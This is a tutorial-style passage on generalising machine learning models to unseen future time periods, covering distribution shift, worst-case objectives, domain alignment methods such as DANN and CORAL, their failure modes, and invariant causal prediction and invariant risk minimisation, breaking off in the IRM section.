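# Generalising to unseen future domains without feedback: domain-invariant representations and their limits under temporal drift

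## Predicting for a period from which there is no data

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine learning model on several sources of data so that it predicts well on a new source, when no data from that source is available during training. In the temporal version, the sources are successive periods, and the new one lies in the future. This problem is common because people train models on past data and then use them for months or years, while fashions, diseases and vocabulary change.

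*A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) collected 37,921 front-facing portraits from American high school yearbooks for historical research. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data sets that changed over real years, uses most of these portraits. Yao and colleagues shrank each one to 32 by 32 grey pixels, trained a classifier to tell male from female students on the years 1930 to 1970, and tested it on portraits from 1971 to 2013. It did much worse on the later portraits than on held-out portraits from the training years. The task was the same, but habits of smiling for the camera, hairstyles and the popularity of glasses had changed, and a classifier that relies on mid-century haircuts will presumably do worse on portraits from 1985. Yao and colleagues also cite a better-known failure, a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches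 remarkably well in 2008 but was predicting double the true figure by 2013.

### Domains, periods and representations

An input $X$ (e.g. a portrait) and its label $Y$ (e.g. male or female) come from a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$, which determines how common each kind of input is and which labels go with it. A *domain* is one source of data with its own joint distribution; *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) equates the domain with the distribution. Some papers, mostly those rooted in the study of causality, call a domain an "environment". A *period* is a domain that covers a stretch of time, such as a year, and $P_t(X,Y)$ is the distribution in period $t$. *Temporal drift* is change in $P_t$ from one period to the next, usually gradual.

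Unlike the boundary between cartoons and photographs, the boundary between two periods is up to whoever prepares the data. Neighbouring periods may well have the same distribution, which Yao and colleagues explicitly allow.

A predictor $f$ takes an input and returns a label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits $f$ into two parts, as most of the field does. One part of the network computes a set of features $Z$, called the *representation*, from the input, and a classifier turns $Z$ into a label. The split matters because many methods for coping with new domains act on $Z$ and leave the rest of the training mostly unchanged.

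The default way to train is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) or, more plainly, pooled training. The learner pools the data from all domains, ignores which domain each example came from, and picks the $f$ with the lowest average loss, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ factors as $P(X)P(Y|X)$ or as $P(Y)P(X|Y)$. The kinds of shift are named according to which factor changes.

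- *Covariate shift*: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y|X)$ stays. More students of both sexes turn up in glasses, but any given face is as likely to be a boy's as before.
- *Label shift*: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X|Y)$ stays. A hospital readmits a larger share of its patients, though the ones who come back have the same mix of illnesses as ever.
- *Concept shift*: $P(Y|X)$ changes. In the title of a research paper, the words "neural network attack" once pointed to computer security and later, more and more, to machine learning (an example from *Wild-Time*).

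These kinds of shift overlap in real data. By Bayes' rule, $P(Y|X)$ is proportional to $P(X|Y)P(Y)$, so a label shift also changes $P(Y|X)$, and all three shifts can happen at once. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) accordingly lets drift affect the inputs, the prevalence of the labels or the relation between the two. The distinction is still useful because concept shift is the hardest to handle. A learner that knew $P(Y|X)$ for every possible input would need nothing more under covariate shift, but under concept shift the best answer from the past can be wrong now, however much of the past the learner has studied.

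### What "without feedback" means

*Feedback* here means any information from the target domain, whether its inputs, its labels or the model's errors on it. Four related settings differ in how much feedback the learner gets.

| Setting | Data for training | From the target, before predicting | From the target, after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled data from one or more other domains | Inputs without labels | Nothing |
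| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several domains, in no particular order | Nothing | Nothing |
| Temporal domain generalisation | Labelled data from past periods, in order | Nothing | Nothing |
| Online learning | Labelled data from all earlier rounds | Nothing | Inputs and labels, in time for the next round |

The entry for online learning follows the protocol in *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* (2022), a paper on recommendation systems. In each round, the operator deploys a model, collects labelled data from that round, and then trains the next model.

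*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) described domain generalisation as a kind of transfer learning in which the learner has no information about the target task during training. A survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), gives the example of training a model on sketches, cartoons and paintings, then using it to classify photographs. Those domains have no natural order, but time periods do, and a method may use that order or ignore it. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the temporal task. In one, the learner has to produce a single model for the next period. In the other, it has to produce model parameters for any later date. Neither version provides data from the target period.

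The ban on feedback from the target also applies to choosing a neural network's settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Trying twenty combinations and keeping the one that scores best on the target uses that feedback. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice as part of the learning problem and call a method without a rule for it incomplete. The *Wild-Time* experiments use data held out from the training periods to make this choice, a tenth of each period for most tasks and a fifth for the hospital tasks.

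### The worst-case objective

With no data from the target, what should training aim for? The usual answer is to name a set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ of domains that might turn up, and to choose the predictor whose highest expected loss over that set is lowest:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} \; \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f)]$$

The solution to this objective is the candidate $f$ that performs best on its own worst domain in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) writes the objective this way and describes it as a game in which an adversary picks the domain after the learner has chosen a predictor.

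Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, chooses the maximum over domains rather than the seemingly more natural average because an average requires a probability for every domain that might occur. Those probabilities would be very hard to specify, let alone compute with. Arjovsky acknowledges that the maximum also has a drawback. If one domain is hopelessly noisy, it dominates the objective, which then cannot distinguish between two predictors that do equally badly there, even when one is better on the easy domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that planning for the worst case is often needlessly conservative, since nobody really expects an adversary to choose the next domain.

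The choice of domains in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ matters more. If it contains only the training domains, the goal is to minimise the error on the worst of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that adding every mixture of the training domains doesn't change this goal, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its parts and can't exceed the largest of them. A more demanding goal requires domains beyond the training data, and the right answer may then reverse.

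A small example of Arjovsky's makes this easy to see. Every domain $e$ generates its data from the same three lines, where each "noise" is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta(e)\,Y + \text{noise}$$

The feature $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, the feature $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the strength $\beta$ of that effect varies from domain to domain. Suppose the two training domains have $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. A linear predictor trained with squared loss on the pooled data is then roughly $0.18X_1 + 0.054X_2$, and its error averages about 0.18 over the two domains. The obvious alternative, $f = X_1$, ignores $X_2$ and has an error of exactly 1 in every domain.

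On the training data, the pooled predictor looks more than five times better than the one that uses only $X_1$. It is better if the next $\beta$ lies between roughly 4 and 30. At $\beta = -200$, which Arjovsky gives as a bad case, its error is about 277. If $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ admits every value of $\beta$, any linear predictor that puts weight on $X_2$ has unbounded error, so the predictor that uses only $X_1$ is preferable. The choice therefore depends on the future range of $\beta$, which can't be determined from two past values.

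### Two futures with the same past

Suppose someone refuses to restrict $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ at all, on the principle that anything might happen. Then no learner can guarantee anything. With labels 0 and 1, the argument takes three lines:

1. Futures A and B share all data up to period $T$, so the learner returns the same $f$ in both.
2. In period $T+1$ the same inputs arrive in both, but every input with label $y$ in A has label $1-y$ in B.
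3. Wherever $f$ is right in A it is wrong in B, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.

Tossing a coin would predict equally well. Neither more past data nor a bigger network helps, because the first line holds for any learner and any amount of data.

The problem remains even without concept shift, when the rule linking inputs to labels never changes. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this easier case. One fixed rule labels every input without noise, and the learner receives every label in some finite region and has to work out the rule for everything outside it. In one example, the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. One candidate rule is "always 0", and each of the others gives label 1 to a single number and 0 to the rest. If the first thousand labels are all 0, they fit "always 0", but they also fit the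 rule that gives label 1 only to 1,001. A learner with a built-in preference for "always 0" will be correct if that is the true rule, but only because of its preference, since the data fit both rules equally well.

Their general result is that, on an infinite set of inputs with more than two candidate rules, no amount of data fixed in advance is enough to recover the rule exactly for every way of dividing the inputs into seen and unseen. Exact recovery is a much stricter standard than a yearbook classifier has to meet, but they also find that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee still needs an assumption that relates the unseen region to the seen one.

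Every method in this field relies on an assumption, stated or not. Arjovsky calls the problem unsolvable without one, and wants an assumption that holds at least approximately in problems people care about and still improves predictions when it holds only approximately. Such an assumption is hard to find because those strong enough to be useful tend to be false.

### From "one attempt" to "seek what does not change"

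The most common assumption is that some property of the data does not change. The related-work discussion in *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* links this assumption to a lack of feedback. The paper calls ordinary domain generalisation "one-shot" because the model faces a single unseen target. Its own recommendation problem is "T-shot", meaning that the model faces a long series of new targets and the learner receives feedback after each. According to the paper, because the learner in the one-shot case never finds out how the model performed on the new domain, existing algorithms focus on the worst case and try to improve it by learning representations that do not vary between domains.

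With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning is roughly as follows. There is only one attempt and no chance to correct it, so it makes sense to guard against the worst domain that might come. A bad domain causes errors through features whose link to the label can change, as it did for $X_2$ at $\beta = -200$. The training domains hint at which features these are, since $\beta$ was 10 in one and 20 in the other. A model that drops the features whose link changed and keeps the rest should therefore do about as well in the new domain as in the old ones.

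This reasoning is plausible, but neither of its main steps is necessary. A learner without feedback doesn't have to plan for the worst case. If it has a decent guess about where the drift is heading, it could minimise its expected error under that guess. The same paper points out, while discussing a different worst-case guarantee, that a future unrelated to the past is hardly realistic, because drift is normally gradual and past data should be informative about what comes next. Dropping the features that changed helps only if the features that have been stable so far remain stable, and by the two-futures argument, past data alone can't show that they will.

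The need to assume some invariance is less disputed than one might expect. Even Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose experiments are the standard argument for pooled training, hold that a learner without test data must assume that training and test domains share some statistical regularity. It remains an open question whether a special training objective finds that regularity any better than plain ERM.

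### Average and worst-period accuracy

Once the later periods have arrived, researchers can score a model on them in two ways, both of which Yao and colleagues report. If $R_t$ is the accuracy in period $t$, *average accuracy* is the mean of $R_t$ over the test periods, and *worst-period accuracy* is the smallest $R_t$ among them. The two can rank models differently. For example, if one model scores 95, 90 and 61 per cent in three successive periods and another scores 80 every time, the first has the higher average accuracy, 82 against 80, but a much lower worst-period accuracy, 61 against 80. The average is probably the better measure for sorting old photographs, but a hospital might well prefer worst-period accuracy.

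Worst-period accuracy is a much weaker criterion than the worst-case objective. It takes the minimum over the few periods that actually occurred, while $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ may contain much harder ones, so a model with respectable worst-period accuracy could still have failed badly in a different future. The worst period also need not be the most distant one, since accuracy on the yearbook portraits was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986.

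### Four positions

People disagree about how to predict for an unseen period. Advocates of invariance train a representation to keep what stayed the same across past periods, and expect it to hold in the next. Advocates of pooling train on all the past data at once, because carefully tuned ERM has performed about as well as the specialised methods. Forecasters treat the drift as a sequence to extrapolate, and build a model for the next period before it arrives. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) lists transition matrices, recurrent networks and differential equations among the tools for this. Others would rather wait for feedback, so they deploy a serviceable model and update it as data from the new period come in, as operators of recommendation systems already do daily or weekly.

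## Making features look alike across domains

Domain alignment is the most direct way to keep what stayed the same. It trains the representation so that the features $Z$ have the same distribution in every training domain. If nobody can tell from $Z$ whether a portrait dates from 1935 or 1965, a classifier that receives only $Z$ can't depend on a haircut that distinguishes the two years. The methods and the theorem behind them come from domain adaptation, where unlabelled inputs from the target domain are available.

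### The adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error that a classifier $h$ makes in a target domain $T$, given its error in the source domain $S$, which supplied the labelled data. Leaving out a sampling term, which shrinks as the learner collects more unlabelled inputs, the limit is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

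Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the source error, the share of source examples that $h$ gets wrong. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor $h^*$, the single classifier that minimises this sum.

The middle term measures how much the two domains differ in ways that affect disagreement between classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, the set the learner chooses from. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate in $S$ and at some rate in $T$. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs in $\mathcal{H}$.

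The proof takes three steps:

1. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half the divergence, by the definition of the divergence.
3. Their rate of disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the two errors of $h^*$. If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.19.

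Ordinary training lowers the source error, and alignment lowers the divergence. Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to do it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. Neither kind of training is designed to lower $\lambda$, and a learner usually can't even measure it because, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, that takes at least some labelled target data.

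This is a good argument for alignment. It requires only that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well in both domains, even if the rule linking inputs to labels differs between them. If such a classifier exists, low source error and low divergence together guarantee low target error, however much the inputs have changed.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training procedure, usually known as DANN. The network has three parts. A feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$ computes $Z$, a label head with parameters $\theta_y$ predicts the label from $Z$, and a domain classifier with parameters $\theta_d$ predicts from $Z$ which domain the example came from. One training step goes as follows:

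1. Draw a batch of examples, half of them from the source with labels and half from the target without.
2. Compute $Z$ for all of them.
3. Run the label head on the source half and compute its loss $L_y$.
4. Run the domain classifier on the whole batch and compute its loss $L_d$.
5. Adjust the label head to lower $L_y$ and the domain classifier to lower $L_d$. Adjust the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and to *raise* $L_d$.

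The combined loss is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \alpha\, L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

which training minimises over $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ and maximises over $\theta_d$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much alignment counts against accuracy on the source. Ganin and colleagues raise it gradually from 0 to 1 in their image experiments, because an untrained domain classifier gives a noisy signal at first.

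Standard software only moves parameters downhill, so step 5 looks awkward to implement. The solution, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), is a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the way forward it passes $Z$ through unchanged. On the way back it flips the sign of the gradient, so that the feature extractor receives the update

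$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \alpha \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the learning rate. Everything else is ordinary gradient descent. The label loss has to be there too, since an extractor that mapped every portrait to the same point would defeat any domain classifier and be useless.

The gains could be large. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Ganin and colleagues' image classifiers on the target domain. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, MNIST-M of the same digits blended into colour photographs, SVHN of photographed house numbers and GTSRB of photographed traffic signs.

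| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

In the direction from MNIST to SVHN, DANN did not improve on the roughly 25 per cent that the network reached without it.

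Their experiment on Amazon reviews gives the theory weaker support. The network had to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product after training on another, such as kitchen appliances after books. Averaged over twelve pairs of products, DANN scored 76.3 per cent and the same network without alignment scored 76.1. Features from an older method, which learns by reconstructing corrupted inputs, raised the plain network's score to 80.3, although they made the products easier to tell apart than the raw text did. Adding DANN to these features lowered the divergence and raised the average to 81.3. These results are consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, but they suggest that divergence is a rough guide to how well features transfer.

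### Matching covariances and kernel means

Adversarial training can be unstable, and there are simpler penalties that require no domain classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalise the difference between the covariance matrices of the features in the two domains. With $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

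where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a network computes two features from a portrait, the first responding to smiles and the second to long hair, and their covariances in two periods are

$$C_S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_T = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_S - C_T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

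The squared entries of the difference sum to 12, and with $d = 2$ the penalty is $12/16 = 0.75$. Smiles vary equally in both periods, so they add nothing. Of the total, 0.5 comes from smiles and long hair being correlated in the first period but not in the second, and 0.25 comes from the smaller variation in hair length. Training adds this penalty to the label loss and changes the features until the two balance.

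On Office, a collection of photographs of office objects from three sources, Sun and Saenko raised average accuracy over the six possible transfers from 70.1 to 72.1 per cent. When they trained without the penalty on one of these transfers, the CORAL distance grew to at least 100 times its value with the penalty. Fine-tuning for accuracy alone therefore seems to make features from the two domains less alike.

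Covariances leave a lot out. If every feature were five units higher in the target, the penalty would be zero, because a covariance is computed after subtracting the mean. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is more thorough. It takes a similarity score $k$, called a kernel, and compares similarity within each domain with similarity across them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)]$$

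where $z, z'$ are independent draws of the features from one domain and $u, u'$ from the other. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning* (2018) uses MMD to align several training domains at once for a target from which there are no data.

### When the classes change places

All three methods match the distribution of $Z$ without using labels, so the match can be perfect even when each class in the source lines up with the opposite class in the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single number as input. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs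 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$.

Sliding the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 aligns the two domains. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Every classifier on $Z$ is wrong at each point in exactly one of the two domains, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets everything wrong on the target. The bound still holds, but $\lambda$ has gone from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100 per cent, which is true of any classifier.

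So alignment can raise $\lambda$, and without target labels the increase will go undetected. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that discarding information to bring domains closer may introduce an unobservable error.

Flipping the target with $z = 2 - x$ would have avoided this problem. It also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, but puts label 1 in the upper half, as in the source. Sliding and flipping align the inputs equally well, so choosing between them requires labels.

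*Class-conditional alignment* uses those labels to match the distribution of $Z$ within each class, $P(Z|Y)$, instead of the overall distribution $P(Z)$. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) does this with one domain classifier per class, each trained only on examples of its own class. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a domain classifier for class 1 would separate the slid domains perfectly, so the penalty would push training away from that map.

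Some classes have so few images that a domain classifier trained on them overfits. Li and colleagues therefore add another domain classifier that covers all classes together, and weight the images so that each class counts equally in every domain. In a domain with 80 dogs and 20 cats, each dog gets weight 0.625 and each cat 2.5, so that both classes total 50. Without the weights, a domain with a higher proportion of cats would look different for that reason alone, and forcing it to look the same can reduce accuracy.

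Matching $P(Z|Y)$ across domains makes the joint distribution of features $Z$ and labels $Y$ match only if the label rates $P(Y)$ also match, as *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) states. Error can still rise in an unseen domain even if $P(Y|Z)$ is the same everywhere. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) describes such a case, in which one value of $Z$ makes up 90 per cent of the seen domain and 10 per cent of the unseen one. If the classifier is often wrong on the other value, its error rises steeply.

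Researchers still use these methods. *C-DGPA* (2025) applies gradient reversal and class-conditional alignment to the prompts of a model that links images and text. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) combines class-conditional alignment with meta-learning and reports the highest average accuracy on four standard benchmarks among the methods it compares.

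### From adaptation to generalisation

When the target is a future period, its inputs are unavailable, so alignment cannot estimate the divergence it is meant to reduce. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an example in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each classify the source perfectly, but only $x_2$ works in the target. In one version, $x_1$ is always 0 in the target, a value that practically never occurs in the source. Unlabelled target inputs reveal this difference, so DANN drops $x_1$ and uses $x_2$. Without those inputs, the source data provide no basis for choosing between the two features.

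A method can still align the training domains with one another. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) describes this as learning a representation that is invariant across those domains, with the "hope" (the paper's own quotation marks) that it will generalise better to the target domain.

Domain generalisation has one advantage over adaptation in that every training domain has labels. Class-conditional alignment in adaptation has to use guessed labels for the unlabelled target, whereas in domain generalisation the learner can check directly that, say, female students from 1935 and 1965 have the same distribution of features. But this check doesn't cover students from 1985, and *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) shows that class-conditional alignment of the training domains isn't enough for generalising to unseen ones.

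### A guarantee for mixtures of the training domains

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, proved a theorem that partly justifies that hope. They consider the *convex hull* of the training domains, which is the set of all distributions obtained by drawing from domain $i$ with probability $\pi_i$.

They first show that if no two training domains have a divergence above $\epsilon$, then no two mixtures of those domains do either. This is because the rate at which any yes-or-no classifier outputs "yes" on a mixture is a weighted average of its rates on the individual domains. Two averages of the same numbers can't differ by more than the largest and smallest of those numbers do.

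For an unseen domain $U$, let $\pi_i$ be the weights of the mixture closest to it, and $\gamma$ the divergence between $U$ and that mixture. Then

$$R_U(h) \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i R_i(h) + \gamma + \epsilon + \text{(mismatch in labelling)}$$

where $R_i(h)$ is the error in training domain $i$, and the last term measures how far the rule that labels $U$ differs from the combined rule of the training domains. If $U$ is itself a mixture and all domains share one labelling rule, then $\gamma$ and the mismatch vanish. Training lowers the errors $R_i$ as usual, and alignment lowers $\epsilon$.

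If the unseen domain is an exact mixture of the training domains and they all share a labelling rule, though, alignment isn't necessary. A model's error on the unseen domain is then exactly the weighted average of its errors on the training domains, so $\epsilon$ can be dropped from the bound, and a model trained on the pooled data has the same guarantee. Alignment can help only by lowering $\gamma$, the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture, which nobody can measure during training.

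There is some evidence that making the training domains look alike also makes an unseen domain harder to tell apart from them. Albuquerque and colleagues trained their method, G2DM, on three of the four kinds of image in the PACS benchmark (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), then measured how well a classifier could separate the fourth from the rest. In most cases, the unseen kind was harder to separate than under pooled training. G2DM's average accuracy was 73.6 per cent, against 71.6 for pooled training, but both figures depend on feedback because the models were chosen by their accuracy on the unseen domain. When models were chosen by their accuracy on the training domains instead, G2DM fell to 65.6 per cent with the same network.

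Their test on brain recordings from 15 people is cleaner. The task was to classify a person's emotional state as positive, neutral or negative after training on other people. They chose models using only people other than the test subject. G2DM reached 55.8 per cent accuracy and pooled training 52.0. DANN scored 55.9, but it also used unlabelled recordings from the test subject.

### Is a later period a mixture of earlier ones?

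A future domain is sometimes nearly a blend of past ones. If a hospital's patients have the same illnesses as before in new proportions, next year's data will be roughly a blend of past years' data. Seasonal changes in shopping may also work this way.

A trend, by contrast, can take the next period outside the hull. Suppose the average of some feature was 1, 2 and 3 in three successive periods. Every mixture of those periods has an average between 1 and 3, so a fourth period with an average of 4 lies outside the hull. The same goes for any measurable quantity that reaches a new high or low, and for anything that no past period contained, such as a new hairstyle. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend collecting more varied domains, since the hull then covers more. But under a steady trend, adding older periods mostly extends the hull away from future periods.

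Gradual drift limits the damage. The latest period alone is a mixture with all the weight on one domain, so $\gamma$ is at most the divergence between the latest period and the next. That divergence may be small one year ahead, but it can grow with each further year. This is also a reason to expect a recent model to keep working for a while, with or without alignment. The bound on $\gamma$ covers only changes in the inputs. When "neural network attack" comes to refer to a different field, the labelling mismatch increases, and aligning past periods can't reduce it.

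The better argument for alignment over time applies the bound to $Z$ instead of $X$. An extractor trained to make the three periods indistinguishable would have to discard the feature whose average went from 1 to 2 to 3. Its rise to 4 in the fourth period then no longer matters, and that period may well lie inside the hull when measured on the remaining features. This works only if the label can be predicted without the discarded features, and it does not protect against a feature that starts to drift later, such as glasses that suddenly become fashionable.

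## Finding features whose link to the label does not change

Domain alignment compares how often each value of the features $Z$ occurs in different domains. A second form of invariance allows the distribution of $Z$ to change, but requires each value of $Z$ to go with the same average label in every domain. If a hospital admits twice as many elderly patients as last year, alignment tries to remove that difference, even though age may predict readmission exactly as before.

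Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which alignment does harm. Label 1 makes up half of the source and nine tenths of the target, and nothing else differs, so a classifier trained on the source alone also works in the target. Aligned features force the classifier to output 1 equally often in both domains. If it is right about the source, it outputs 1 for half of the target and can be correct there at most 60 per cent of the time. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20 per cent, which looks like a slip.)

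### Causes as stable predictors

The idea of looking for a stable link comes from research on cause and effect. If somebody interferes with any variable other than $Y$, the direct causes of $Y$ may take unusual values, but the way all of them together produce $Y$ stays the same. A predictor that relies on an effect of $Y$ may become unreliable, because the interference may change how $Y$ produces that effect.

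Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this around and used stability to search for causes. They assume that some set $S^*$ of input variables satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X_k^e + \varepsilon^e$$

in every domain $e$. The inputs may have any distribution, and it may differ between domains. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ may not differ, and neither may the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$, which has to be independent of the variables in $S^*$. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if nobody interferes with $Y$ itself. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, works as follows:

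1. Pick a subset $S$ of the input variables.
2. Regress $Y$ on $S$, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every domain. If they are not, reject $S$.
3. Repeat this for every possible subset, including the empty one.
4. Return the variables that belong to all the subsets that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5 per cent of the time, then with probability at least 95 per cent the method returns no variable outside $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ passes unless the test wrongly rejects it, and when $S^*$ passes, a variable outside it can't belong to every subset that passed.

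One example uses data on gene activity from ordinary cells and from experiments that switched off other genes. The activity of a gene called YMR321C clearly varies more in the experiments, so the empty subset fails. The difference is no longer significant once the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, is taken into account, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes. The method therefore returns YPL273W, or nothing if some subset without that gene also passes.

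The method often returns no causes, by design. With a single domain there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method names no causes. Adding domains can only enlarge the set of causes that the data identify, which is a good reason to keep past years separate instead of shuffling them together. Peters and colleagues show that one may divide a single data set into domains by any variable that $Y$ doesn't influence. Calendar years qualify, as long as the relation between $Y$ and its causes isn't itself drifting. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) looks for relations that do not change over time, without requiring known domains.

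The main obstacle is the search over subsets. Twenty variables have more than a million subsets, and a 32 by 32 portrait has 1,024 pixels. No single pixel causes anyone to be labelled male or female, so a network first has to construct any stable predictors from the pixels.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to learn those predictors. A small example shows which kind of stability they look for. In each domain,

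$$X_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1)$$

where the brackets give the variance of the noise. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear predictor of $Y$ then has these coefficients:

| Inputs | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
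| Both | 0.091 for $X_1$, 0.909 for $X_2$ | 0.048 for $X_1$, 0.952 for $X_2$ |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both domains, and the average of $Y$ for a given $X_1$ also stays the same. But alignment would discard $X_1$ because its variance doubles, and invariant causal prediction would reject it because the variance of the errors doubles too.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) searches for a representation with this property. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that computes $Z$ from the input, $w$ the classifier on top of it, and $R_e(f)$ the expected loss, or risk, of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$. The problem is

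$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$$

IRM allows only representations $\Phi$ for which a single classifier on top of $\Phi$ is the best choice in every domain, and among these it picks the one with the lowest total error. A representation together with such a classifier is an *invariant predictor*. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the constraint means that the average label given $Z$ is the same in every domain, for all values of $Z$ that the domains share. Minimising the total error matters because a constant representation, which is useless for prediction, also satisfies the constraint when the labels are balanced.

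Arjovsky and colleagues compare a link that held in past domains to a scientific law to explain why it should hold in a new one. When the same equations describe a falling apple and the orbits of planets, they probably describe other things as well. The comparison is somewhat convincing when the past domains differ a lot, but ten nearly identical years would be much weaker evidence that the link will hold.

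### Replacing the classifier with the number 1

Checking one candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for every domain, and each adjustment to $\Phi$ changes all those classifiers. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this two-level problem generally infeasible.

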